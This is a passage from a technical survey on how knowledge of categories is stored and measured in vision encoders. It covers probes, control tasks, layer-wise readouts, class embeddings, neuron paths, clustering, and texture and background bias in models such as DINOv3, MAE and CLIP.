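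Recognising dogs looks much more like a skill than a belief. The network improves gradually over training and never produces a statement. If this is right, researchers may find no separate record of what dogs look like, only the steps the network uses to classify them.

However, philosophers dispute this distinction. Some hold that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, namely that a certain way of doing it works, and that people can know such a fact without being able to put it into words. If so, a vision model's lack of words wouldn't show that it lacks facts. Others treat all knowledge of facts as an ability. A language model's "Paris" would then be the result of a skill too, and the two kinds of model would differ less than they seem to. Brogaard (2016), in *Knowledge-How and Perceptual Learning*, argues that both of the main accounts of knowing how are right, but about different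 types of it.

Networks also may not have skills in the full sense, because many of these arguments are about intentional action and an image encoder doesn't intend anything. The encyclopedia describes a similar debate about ants, which seem to know how to carry food back to the nest. Their behaviour resembles human skill in some ways but may not come from the same kind of mental state.

In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) adapted five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models. The strictest definition about belief requires a model to be confident of a true statement and everything that follows from it, and to believe nothing that contradicts it. They tested Llama-3 on the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model agreed, and also agreed that platypuses have fur, but it answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do. On this definition,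 therefore, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this on a looser definition, which requires only that a belief usually leads to correct predictions about relevant matters.

All five definitions are about knowing *that* something is the case, so they need a statement, which an image encoder doesn't produce. Even for language models, only 11% of the philosophers Fierro and colleagues surveyed said the models know things now, compared with 34% of the computer scientists. Most in both groups accepted that non-human entities can have knowledge, so their doubts were mostly about these particular systems.

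A related objection is that the vectors may not represent anything. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that a rock and a thermometer also convey information. A representation, unlike information in this sense, can be wrong. A classifier that labels a fox "dog" has made a mistake, because its builders trained it to give the right label, but it's harder to say what would make an encoder's vector for the fox wrong.

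Doubts about the word "knowledge" don't make the experiments less useful. A researcher can still test whether an encoder's vector for a greyscale banana carries the color yellow, whatever the result is called. But the definition of knowledge does affect which evidence is needed. A probe is enough if knowledge includes everything decodable, but a researcher who counts only what the model uses must also intervene in the network.

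### Substitutes for a question

Researchers have found several ways to get an answer out of a vision model without a text prompt.

| Substitute | What the researcher does | What serves as the answer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Trains a simple classifier on the encoder's vectors | The classifier's prediction for new pictures | The answer may be visible in the picture, or the model may not use it |
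| Crop | Shows only part of a training picture, such as the background | The labels of the pictures with the closest vectors | The background may give the object away, as water does for a boat |
| Hidden region | Covers part of a picture | The pixels or vectors that the model predicts there | The visible surroundings may be enough to fill the gap |
| Surprising video | Shows an impossible event, such as a ball that vanishes behind a screen | The size of the model's prediction error | The clip may be hard to predict for some other reason |
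| Caption encoder | Compares the picture's vector with vectors for written phrases | The closest phrase | The knowledge may have come from the captions |

Crops and hidden regions work best for finding out what a model associates with a particular picture. Wang and colleagues describe a test by Meehan and others that looks up a training picture's nearest neighbours in a labelled public collection. If the neighbours' labels agree strongly, the test counts the picture as memorised. The test needs no text, but it needs labels written by people.

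Only a probe or a caption encoder lets the researcher choose a relation freely. With a probe, the researcher chooses the relation by labelling the training pictures, for example by a fruit's color or by where it grows. With a caption encoder, the researcher can write a different phrase. But a pure vision model has no link to written phrases, so someone has to train one, and this can change the model. When Gjølbye and colleagues fine-tuned one of the large DINOv3 models on pictures paired with written or spoken captions, it became better at placing synonyms close together, even though the pictures contained no detectable text. A researcher who tested only the fine-tuned model would find it hard to tell how much of this it had learned from images alone.

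## What does a simple classifier on frozen features measure?

Researchers most often test an image encoder by training a linear probe or another simple classifier on its output vectors, or features. The features are called frozen because the encoder's weights stay fixed while the classifier learns. Papers on new encoders usually report such a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, which measures how well it predicts that dataset's labels from the features and may not show how much the encoder knows.

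The main alternative is fine-tuning, which continues training the encoder itself on labelled photographs. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) explains that a frozen encoder tests the quality of the representation, while fine-tuning tests how good a starting point the weights are. Fine-tuning gives higher accuracy, but for a "Large" vision transformer it adjusts 304 million weights, compared with about 1 million for a linear classifier. Recent papers report fine-tuning less and less.

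### The similarity-weighted vote

A k-NN classifier needs no training. *Growing to See* (2026) describes the version that DINOv3's developers use. The researcher runs the encoder on all 1,281,167 ImageNet training photographs and saves each vector with its label. For a new photograph with vector $z$, the program finds the $k$ saved vectors with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Each of these neighbours then votes for its own label, and closer neighbours count for more. The score of class $c$ is

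$$\mathrm{score}(c) = \sum_{i \in N_k(z)} \frac{\exp(\cos(z,z_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j \in N_k(z)} \exp(\cos(z,z_j)/\tau)}\; \mathbb{1}[y_i = c]$$

where $N_k(z)$ is the set of neighbours, $y_i$ is the label of neighbour $i$, and $\tau$ is 0.07. The class with the highest score wins.

Suppose a new photograph shows a husky and $k$ is five. The middle column below gives each neighbour's weight relative to that of the closest neighbour.

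| Neighbour's label | Similarity | Relative weight | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.472 |
| Husky | 0.76 | 0.565 | 0.266 |
| Wolf | 0.70 | 0.240 | 0.113 |
| Wolf | 0.68 | 0.180 | 0.085 |
| Wolf | 0.66 | 0.135 | 0.064 |

"Husky" gets 0.738 and "wolf" 0.262, so the classifier predicts "husky". If every neighbour's vote counted equally, "wolf" would have won three to two.

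### The linear probe

A linear probe learns a weight vector $w_c$ and an offset $b_c$ for each class, and scores the class by $w_c^\top z + b_c$. Logistic regression chooses these numbers to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(w_{y_i}^{\top} z_i + b_{y_i})}{\sum_{c}\exp(w_c^{\top} z_i + b_c)} \;+\; \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is large when the probe gives the correct label a low probability. The second discourages large weights, and some researchers leave it out. For vectors of 768 numbers and 1,000 classes, the probe has 769,000 parameters. It can only draw flat boundaries between classes, so it is accurate only if the encoder has already separated them fairly well.

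Siméoni and colleagues train the probe on the class token from DINOv3's last layer for ten passes through the training photographs. They try 30 combinations of settings and keep the one that does best on ImageNet's validation photographs. They report accuracy on those same photographs, so the result is slightly too high, as it is for other encoders they evaluate the same way.

### Current scores

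*Attention, Please!* compares the methods on encoders of about 300 million parameters. The table includes an attentive probe, which learns how much weight to give each image patch before it classifies the image. All figures are the percentage of ImageNet validation photographs that each method classifies correctly.

| Encoder | Training | k-NN | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
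| MAE | Filling in pixels | 58.2 | 76.0 | 79.3 | 85.9 |
| CAPI | Filling in representations | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 | – |
| DINOv2 | Matching and filling in | 83.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 | – |
| DINOv3 | Matching and filling in | 85.3 | 86.6 | 87.1 | – |
| CLIP | Captions | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | – |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 84.4 | 85.2 | 87.0 | – |

The largest encoders do a little better. In linear-probe tests by Siméoni and colleagues, DINOv3 scores 88.4% and DINOv2 87.3%. The best encoder they tested themselves, a caption-trained model described in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scores 89.3%. Pure vision models have therefore almost caught up with caption-trained ones on this measure. On a newer set of photographs of the same classes, the gap between the top model and DINOv3 shrinks from 0.9 points to 0.2.

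Differences of a point or less between papers mean little. Bolya and colleagues list the largest DINOv2 at 86.5%, but with smaller input images than Siméoni and colleagues used.

### The names come from the probe

An encoder can score 88% without storing any class names, because the names come only from the labels used to train the probe. If someone swapped the labels "husky" and "wolf" throughout the data, the probe would learn the swapped names and score exactly the same. The score depends on whether the encoder places huskies near other huskies and apart from wolves.

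The class names are also stored in a classifier that is separate from the encoder. DINOv3's developers released an ImageNet classifier only for their largest model, so *CanViT* (2026) had to train its own for the five smaller encoders. Without a classifier, the smaller encoders compute the same vectors but can't output a class.

The grouping may partly reflect human choices. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), DINOv2's developers collected web images that resembled existing collections, including ImageNet's training photographs. The training data therefore over-represent the categories in the test. This help doesn't seem essential, since Web-DINO, which trained on web images that exclude copies of ImageNet pictures, still scores 85.9%. But Web-DINO has about six times as many weights as DINOv2, which may have raised its score.

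### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe with 769,000 adjustable numbers and over a million labelled examples might learn much of a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using the language model ELMo. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from ELMo's vector for that word in a sentence, with 45 options to choose from.

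For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random option and kept it the same in every sentence. "Dog" might always be number 17. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its number. They define

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe was barely better at grammar but could memorise far more. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer to ten units, it still scored 97.2% on the real task, and its control accuracy fell to 80.6%.

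Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than the second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognising individual words.

In a control task for language, a probe can memorise a random label for "dog" and use it whenever the word recurs in a new sentence. A control task for images can assign the random labels to classes, because individual photographs don't recur in the same way. Suppose a probe separates living things from artefacts, and a researcher concludes that the encoder represents that distinction. As a control, the researcher could split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into two random groups and train the same probe to tell them apart. If it does nearly as well, the first result may show only that the encoder separates individual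 classes. The probe could easily do well on the random groups, because if each class formed a tight cluster, a flat boundary in 768 dimensions could separate almost any random split of 1,000 clusters.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a representation may contain the information needed for the control task even though the labels are random. In Hewitt and Liang's task, the random label depends only on the word, and ELMo's vector carries information about which word it is. Low selectivity may therefore come from a rich representation as well as from a powerful probe. Low selectivity is a good reason to distrust a probe's accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the encoder contributed nothing.

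### Untrained encoders and the number of labels

Comparison with an untrained network is another check, as it was for DINOv2's grouping of printed nouns. Hewitt and Liang did this for ELMo by replacing the layers above its word vectors with untrained ones. A linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy, less than a percentage point below its accuracy on the trained layers, so almost all of that accuracy could be reached without training those layers.

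A probe's accuracy also depends on the number of labelled examples it is trained on. Hewitt and Liang report that Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found in 2018 that untrained networks did almost as well as trained ones on part-of-speech tagging, but that trained networks did clearly better when the probes had fewer examples. A probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise many separate cases, so with a small training set its accuracy depends more on the encoder.

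Current vision papers train probes on very different numbers of labels. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) trains some of its ImageNet probes on 50 photographs per class (50,000 in total) and others on the full set of nearly 1.3 million. Two scores from the same encoder can therefore measure different things. The score from 50,000 photographs shows how well the encoder had grouped the classes before the probe saw many labels, while the score from the full set shows how well a linear classifier can do when labels are plentiful.

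### More powerful probes

A more powerful probe can find information that a linear one misses. Let the columns of $X$ be the vectors of the image patches. An attentive probe learns a query vector $u$ and a matrix $W_V$, and computes

$$a = \mathrm{softmax}(X^\top u), \qquad y = W_V X a$$

The entries of $a$ are the weights of the image patches, and $y$ is the input to a linear classifier. In a photograph of a bird on a lake, the probe can give most of the weight to the patches that show the bird. Practical versions use several queries, and some of these learn to focus on particular parts, such as beaks or feet.

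An attentive probe helps some encoders much more than others. In *Attention, Please!*, it adds 7.9 points for the Base-size MAE (from 67.7% to 75.6%) but only 0.4 for a DINOv3 of the same size. MAE isn't trained to produce a single vector that summarises the picture, so information about the class stays spread over the image patches. CAPI has no summary vector, so *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) reports attentive probes instead of linear ones.

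Extra capacity doesn't fully explain the gain. A slimmed-down attentive probe with just over 200,000 trainable parameters scored 70.3% on the Base-size MAE, beating the linear probe, which has almost four times as many. It did better because it could give some parts of the image more weight than others.

*Semantically Steerable Image Tokenization* (2026) compares several methods for turning images into short sequences of vectors, and distinguishes how much class information the vectors contain from how easily a classifier can read it. The best methods led a rival method by less with a trained attentive probe than with a k-NN classifier, so part of their k-NN lead came from making class information easier to read. They still led with the probe, which suggests that their vectors also contained more class information.

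### The score depends on where one reads

Most probes read the encoder's last layer, but an earlier layer may work better. Bolya and colleagues tested each layer of their 50-layer encoder on classification, questions about pictures, and spatial tasks such as finding objects. For many tasks, performance peaked before the last layer and then fell quickly. When they connected a language model to layer 47, the combined system averaged 65.9 on questions about charts and documents, compared with 56.6 when they used layer 50. Layer 50 was slightly better for writing captions.

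One explanation is that the last few layers convert general information into the particular vector that the training loss requires. Pure vision models show the same effect. DINOv2 is weak at reading text in pictures, and its results on that task are best in the middle of the network and drop sharply by the end.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) trained nearly 90,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and 18 image sets, reading eight points in every layer. The neurons between the two steps of the fully connected part gave the highest accuracy in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and image set. Layer outputs did so in 5.9%, although probes usually read the last layer's output. Dai and colleagues had looked for facts at the same kind of neuron in BERT.

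The choice of where to read the features matters most for pictures unlike those the encoder trained on. For the Large DINOv2, reading from the best point instead of the last layer added only 0.1 percentage points to a score of 99.6% on photographs of flowers. On Quickdraw, a collection of simple drawings, it added 8.4 percentage points to a score of 59.6%. Testing only the last layer would therefore make DINOv2 seem much worse at separating drawings than it is.

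These gains are upper limits, because Odonnat and colleagues picked the best point after seeing the test results. The neurons inside the fully connected part also usually form a longer vector than the layer's output, so the probe has more weights to adjust, and some of the neurons' advantage may come from that extra capacity. Either way, a single probe score describes only one place in the encoder.

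### MAE probes weakly and fine-tunes well

MAE is the clearest case of a low probe score understating an encoder. He and colleagues found that the default Large version scored 73.5% with a linear probe, 81.0% when they fine-tuned only the encoder's last layer, and 84.9% when they fine-tuned all of it. MoCo v3, which trains by matching views, scored higher than MAE with a linear probe but lower when one or more layers were fine-tuned.

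Kaiming He and colleagues also varied the depth of MAE's decoder. The encoder scored 65.5% on the linear probe with a one-layer decoder and 73.5% with an eight-layer decoder. After fine-tuning, the two encoders were almost equal, at 84.8% and 84.9%. When the decoder is shallow, the encoder's last layers have to do more of the pixel reconstruction, which makes the class harder for a linear probe to read from them.

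A low probe score is therefore weak evidence that information is missing, because an encoder may hold information that a linear probe can't extract. Similarly, the language models in Calderon and colleagues' tests had encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly.

Fine-tuning is a poor way to prove this, however, because the labels can add information that the encoder didn't have. When He and colleagues trained the same network from scratch on the labelled photographs, it got 82.5%, so only the remaining 2.4 points of MAE's 84.9% clearly depend on what it learned before it received labels. The attentive probe gives better evidence because it leaves the encoder's weights fixed. With a linear probe, the Base-size MAE scored 67.7% from the class token and 66.7% from a plain average of the image patches' vectors. With the attentive probe it scored 75.6%, so the additional class information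 must already have been in those vectors.

### Why researchers keep using probes

Probes take so little compute that a researcher can run thousands of them, computing the features once and training several classifiers on them in parallel. They also make encoders comparable, because every encoder gets the same photographs and the same kind of classifier. Many people also use encoders this way, with the weights frozen. Siméoni and colleagues built an object detector on a frozen DINOv3, training only 100 million additional weights, and it slightly outperformed detectors whose builders had retrained the whole encoder.

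The score also predicts how useful an encoder is, at least among encoders with similar training. The table below uses results from Siméoni and colleagues. The first two columns of figures give linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet and on iNaturalist 2021, a collection of plant and animal photographs. The last column shows how well the encoder's vectors match different photographs of the same artwork in the Metropolitan Museum, scored out of 100.

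| Encoder | Training | ImageNet | Species | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franca | Images only | 84.8 | 70.6 | 27.2 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 85.9 | 74.1 | 35.2 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 87.3 | 86.1 | 44.6 |
| DINOv3 | Images only | 88.4 | 89.8 | 55.4 |
| EVA-CLIP | Captions | 87.9 | 83.5 | 0.5 |
| SigLIP 2 | Captions | 89.1 | 82.7 | 13.9 |
| Perception Encoder | Captions | 89.3 | 87.0 | 10.6 |

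The four encoders trained only on images rank in the same order in every column. With caption-trained encoders included, the ImageNet score is a much weaker predictor of the other scores. EVA-CLIP beats DINOv2 on ImageNet but almost completely fails to match artworks, probably because captions rarely distinguish one vase from another.

The top ImageNet score also doesn't guarantee the best vision-language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of encoders and language models on eleven tests. The largest Perception Encoder came 14th with one language model and 34th with another, while versions of SigLIP 2 took the first five places.

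### Probes and the three tests

Probe accuracy can satisfy only the second of the three tests for stored knowledge, that the network acquired the information in training. This requires a comparison with an untrained network, using the same probe and the same number of labels. If the probe is much more accurate on the trained network, that is good evidence that the encoder learned during training to group the pictures by the labeled categories.

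An ordinary ImageNet score can't meet the first test, because the answer is visible in the photograph, as with the husky. A probe can help with this test only on pictures that leave out the answer, such as the bananas shown in greyscale. Accuracy on new photographs also doesn't show whether the encoder has memorised a particular training image.

The third test is whether the model uses the information. No probe that only reads the vectors can determine this, as Huang and Chang's counting experiment showed.

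## Where does knowledge of categories sit?

A classifier's output layer is a kind of built-in probe. It contains one weight vector per class, and training adjusts these vectors together with the rest of the network. The learned link between how dogs look and the class "dog" is the nearest thing a classifier has to a stored fact. This link certainly affects the output, whereas the network may not use the information that an added probe finds.

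### Class weight vectors

In a Base-size vision transformer with 1,000 classes, the output layer is a matrix $E$ with 1,000 rows of 768 numbers. The model multiplies it by the final vector of the class token, $x_{\text{cls}}$, and converts the results into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(E\,x_{\text{cls}})$$

The row for "zebra" produces a high score when the class token's vector points in a similar direction. It works as a template for zebras, but one that is compared with vectors, not pixels. The earlier layers first have to turn pictures of zebras into vectors that point in roughly that direction, so the link from appearance to class depends on those layers as well as on the row.

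In 2023, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the same matrix to vectors from earlier layers. This is possible because those vectors are as long as the rows of $E$. For position $i$ after layer $b$, the scores for all classes are

$$p_i^b = E\,x_i^b$$

Geva and colleagues used the language-model version of this step when they turned the vector for "Iron Man" into a list of words. To measure how clearly a vector points to the correct class, Vilas and colleagues compute

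$$r = 1 - \frac{n}{|C|}$$

where $n$ is the number of classes that score higher than the correct one and $|C|$ is the number of classes. If the correct class ranks first, $r$ is 1.

The tests covered seven classifiers and mostly used five photographs from each ImageNet class. The correct class ranked first for 60.7% of image patches in the last layer of ViT-B/32, a Base model with patches of 32 × 32 pixels, and for 72.6% in a Large model. Training had applied $E$ only to the class token in these models, so it had not directly rewarded the image patches for matching $E$. The average $r$ rose through the layers for both image patches and the class token.

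In ViT-B/32, 95.6% of photographs had at least one image patch for which the correct class ranked first, although the model classified only 81.7% of photographs correctly. So even in some photographs that the model misclassified, at least one patch gave evidence for the correct class. But this is a weak test, because each photograph has 49 patches and the correct class has to rank first for only one of them.

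Image patches need information from one another to represent the correct class. When Vilas and colleagues blocked attention between image patches, the share of patches for which the correct class ranked first fell from 60.7% to 0.1%. Blocking attention between the patches and the class token left that share unchanged, so the patches don't get the class from the class token.

### Attention and fully connected layers

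The matrix $E$ can also help to find category information in the weights. The second matrix of each fully connected part, $W_{\text{out}}$, contains the neurons' output vectors, the kind that Dai and colleagues rewrote in BERT. The product

$$P = E\,W_{\text{out}}^{\top}$$

gives the strength with which each neuron pushes the output towards each class. In the deeper layers, Vilas and colleagues found much closer matches between neurons and classes than in an untrained network. One neuron in layer 11 of ViT-B/32 favours rackets, tennis balls, ping-pong balls, volleyballs and croquet balls. Another favours five breeds of dog.

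Attention layers have similar vectors, but these match the classes less closely. Attention layers also raise the score of the correct class earlier in the network and in more image patches. The fully connected parts have their main effect in about the second-to-last layer, which is later than the early and middle layers where language models seem to look up facts about a subject. In that second-to-last layer, the most active neurons favoured the correct class more often when the model classified the photograph correctly.

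The location also depends on the model's design. One of the seven classifiers averages its image patches instead of using a class token, and it showed little sign of neurons dedicated to classes. Vilas and colleagues suggest that this model may spread each category over many neurons.

Vilas and colleagues also compared $E$ with ordinary linear probes, trained on ten photographs per class for every position and layer. In some layers the probes identified the class more accurately. But when the researchers removed image patches and measured the model's accuracy, the probes' scores didn't significantly predict which patches the model needed for its decision.

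### From colors to classes

The class vectors show only how strongly a layer favours the listed classes, but early layers may respond to other properties. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, looked for these properties by labelling neurons with words. They showed each network about 113,000 images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. CLIP then scored how well each of 20,000 common English words fitted those images, and the best-fitting word became the neuron's label.

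They applied this to four Base-size vision transformers: a supervised classifier, DINOv2, MAE and CLIP. In each layer they kept only labels that fitted better than the layer's average, which left 309 to 331 of 768 neurons. Colors were the most common labels in the first layer and had almost disappeared by the last. Textures and materials were common in the early and middle layers, and objects, animals and plants dominated the late ones.

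The labels also became more varied with depth, from fewer than 100 different labels in early layers to about twice as many in late layers. In the first layer of the supervised classifier, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas most labels in the late layers appeared only once or twice. The labels depended partly on how the model was trained. In MAE, almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers had textures or materials as labels, which fits its training to fill in missing pixels.

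ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network, followed the same order. Its early units respond only to small areas of the picture, so simple properties have to come first. A vision transformer can combine information from the whole picture in its first layer, yet it also starts with colors. Getting from pixels to a category may require several steps of processing.

The labels are rough, however. An earlier user study of the method found that only about 55–80% of its descriptions fit. The words also come from CLIP, so a DINOv2 neuron may have the label "elephant" even if it responds to something with no simple English name. And a label doesn't show whether the neuron affects the output.

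### Neuron paths

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, tested neurons by changing them. They first applied Dai and colleagues' knowledge-neuron score to two classifiers of the same design, one trained on labels throughout and the other an MAE encoder later trained on labels. The layers with the most high-scoring neurons in one model had the fewest in the other, so category knowledge has no fixed layer even within this design.

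They then looked for one neuron in every layer that together had the most influence on the output. Let $F_x$ be the probability of the correct class for picture $x$, and let $\bar w^1, \dots, \bar w^N$ be the normal values of the chosen neurons. Their joint score is

$$\mathrm{JAS} = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \bar w^n \int_0^1 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{\partial F_x(\alpha \bar w^1, \dots, \alpha \bar w^N)}{\partial w^l}\, d\alpha$$

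The formula raises all the chosen neurons together from zero to their normal values and adds up their effects on the probability. The search starts in the first layer, keeps the neuron with the best score, and then looks for the best addition in the next layer. In a 12-layer model, the resulting path contains 12 of the model's 36,864 neurons.

The table gives the change in ImageNet accuracy, in percentage points, when the researchers set a path to zero or doubled its values. The last column is for the most active neuron in each layer instead of a path.

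| Model | Path set to zero | Path doubled | Most active neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | −2.40 | +2.04 | +0.07 |
| ViT-B/32 | −3.81 | +3.06 | −0.15 |
| ViT-L/32 | −5.28 | +5.02 | +0.16 |
| MAE-B/16 | −26.50 | +7.28 | −2.80 |

A dozen neurons can evidently affect accuracy, especially in MAE. But the search used each picture's correct label to choose neurons that support that label, so it isn't surprising that doubling them improves accuracy. In the three supervised models, removing the whole path also left most answers unchanged, so these neurons don't hold the category by themselves.

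Pictures of one class tended to share certain neurons in most layers, and classes with similar meanings had similar paths. When Wang and colleagues kept only the five neurons per layer that appeared most often for a class and set all the others in the fully connected parts to zero, accuracy on new pictures was still 54.1%. However, they chose which neurons to keep using each picture's true class, which partly reveals the answer. Keeping the most active neurons instead gave 53.2%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that each class has its own small set of neurons.

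### Categories in an encoder without labels

A self-supervised encoder may map pictures of zebras to the same region of its vector space, but it has no matrix $E$ and therefore no row for "zebra". The weights store this mapping, and a researcher can look for the resulting clusters without training a classifier.

Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026), in *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, did this with photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They used 200 pictures of each of 60 mammal and bird species, cropped to the animal, and computed a DINOv3 vector for each picture. They reduced the vectors to two dimensions and ran a clustering program without giving it the number of species. The clusters scored 0.943 on a measure that reaches 1 when the clusters match the species exactly. A person who named each cluster once would have labelled 94.6% of the clustered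 pictures correctly.

The clusters can be finer than species. When Markoff and colleagues set the program to make smaller clusters, some separated young animals from adults, males from females, or animals with different coats. People chose species as the standard for the test, but nothing in the encoder marks species as the right level of grouping, whereas a class list fixes that level in advance.

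Clustering also works for man-made categories, though less well. *Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (2025) reports that an earlier method, which clusters DINOv2's vectors, reached 78.9% accuracy on *Food101*, a collection of photographs of 101 dishes.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, compared networks with people's judgments of which objects are similar. The 1,854 objects included animals, tools, vehicles and furniture. Encoders trained by matching views, such as SimCLR, formed clusters that fitted these broad categories about as well as supervised classifiers' clusters did, but MAE's clusters fitted them poorly.

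Takahashi and colleagues also tried to pair each object in a network with the same object in the human data, using only the distances between objects. The best CLIP models got about 20% of the pairs right and some supervised classifiers about 10%. No self-supervised encoder did better than chance, even though the encoders had formed sensible broad groups. They conclude that language helps networks acquire the finer structure. They didn't test DINOv2 or DINOv3, so the gap may be smaller for current encoders.

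The largest DINOv3 models connect some categories with their written names. Gjølbye and colleagues found that the models' vectors for these printed words align with their vectors for pictures of the objects the words name.

### The hierarchy of classes

A terrier is a dog, and a dog is an animal. A list of 1,000 separate classes doesn't include these relations, so training treats "terrier" and "whale" as equally wrong answers for a picture of a poodle.

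Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for the hierarchy in DINOv2. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a vector from a few active features out of a long list, here 12,288. Olson and colleagues trained one on the class token at each of the 40 layers and noted which ImageNet classes activated each feature. If a feature responds to the set of classes $C_k$, and $h_k$ is the narrowest category in the ImageNet hierarchy that includes them all, its coverage is

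$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}$$

where $L(h_k)$ is the set of all classes in that category. A feature at layer 24 responded to seven kinds of bird and had a coverage of 0.119, because ImageNet has 59 bird classes. Most other features at that layer responded either to a single class or to many unrelated ones. At layer 36, 90 features responded to several classes and had a coverage of exactly 1. They matched categories such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

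These categories are fairly narrow. ImageNet has only two classes of whale, so a feature can cover the whole category by responding to just those two. Olson and colleagues also don't report the count for an untrained network, which would make the count of 90 more informative.

Broad categories are harder to find. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, asked people to pick the odd one out of three pictures. For a network, the odd one out is the picture whose vector is furthest from the other two. When two of the pictures came from the same class, supervised classifiers and encoders trained to match images with captions agreed with the majority of people in 82–94% of cases. Other models agreed less often, including one trained to write captions, which reached 70.4%. When all three pictures came from very different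 categories, agreement fell to 36.1% for a supervised Base model, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. DINOv2 reached 57.4%, not far below the 61.9% agreement among people.

In the supervised model, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, color or background. After Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned it on simulated human judgments, lizards moved closer to other animals. All the models they fine-tuned scored 65.7–68.6% on the broad comparisons.

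There is therefore much better evidence that networks group terriers with other dogs than that they group dogs with other animals. That makes sense if networks learn categories from appearance, because terriers look like other dogs, while dogs look little like fish. Distances between vectors may also understate what a network holds, because the vectors could contain a feature shared by all animals that has little effect on the overall distance.

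### Is it knowledge or a decision rule?

A sceptic can object that a classifier doesn't know what a dog is and has only a rule for separating pictures with different labels. The rule may rest on fur texture or on the lawn behind the dog. The evidence for this objection is stronger for backgrounds than for texture.

The claim about texture comes mainly from a 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and others, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an airplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional networks usually classified the images by texture, while people classified them by shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues point out that the texture also covered the background, which gave it more weight, and that people answered by clicking on icons that showed shapes.

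Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed one kind of information at a time. They cut pictures into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt local shape, smoothed the surfaces to reduce texture, or removed the color. The table shows what percentage of the original accuracy remained.

| | Tiles shuffled | Texture smoothed | Color removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
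| ResNet50, modern training | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Local shape mattered most for every network, but the comparison isn't quite even. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape, so networks may depend on texture more than the table suggests. A redesigned version of the 2019 test also gives a standard ResNet-50 a lower texture score, 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the original (*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, 2026).

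The experiment by Vilas and colleagues is direct evidence about backgrounds. They removed every image patch that showed the object and checked the patches that showed only its surroundings. The correct class still ranked first for 38.7% of these patches, compared with 56.2% when the object was present. The shape of the gap may have revealed something about the object's outline, but the class vectors seem to include typical surroundings. Caption-trained encoders also associate objects with their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reports that CLIP's most frequent predictions for pictures with a railway track in the background were locomotive, bullet train and freight car.

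The usual reply is that a rule learned from data is still stored information, and there is good evidence that these rules are learned. The two versions of ResNet50 in the table have the same design, but the one with modern training kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when the tiles were shuffled. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 on other kinds of pictures, it relied more on texture for satellite images, where fields and housing differ mainly in their surface patterns, and more on color for medical ones. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) made classifiers less dependent on backgrounds by training them on pictures that put objects in new surroundings.

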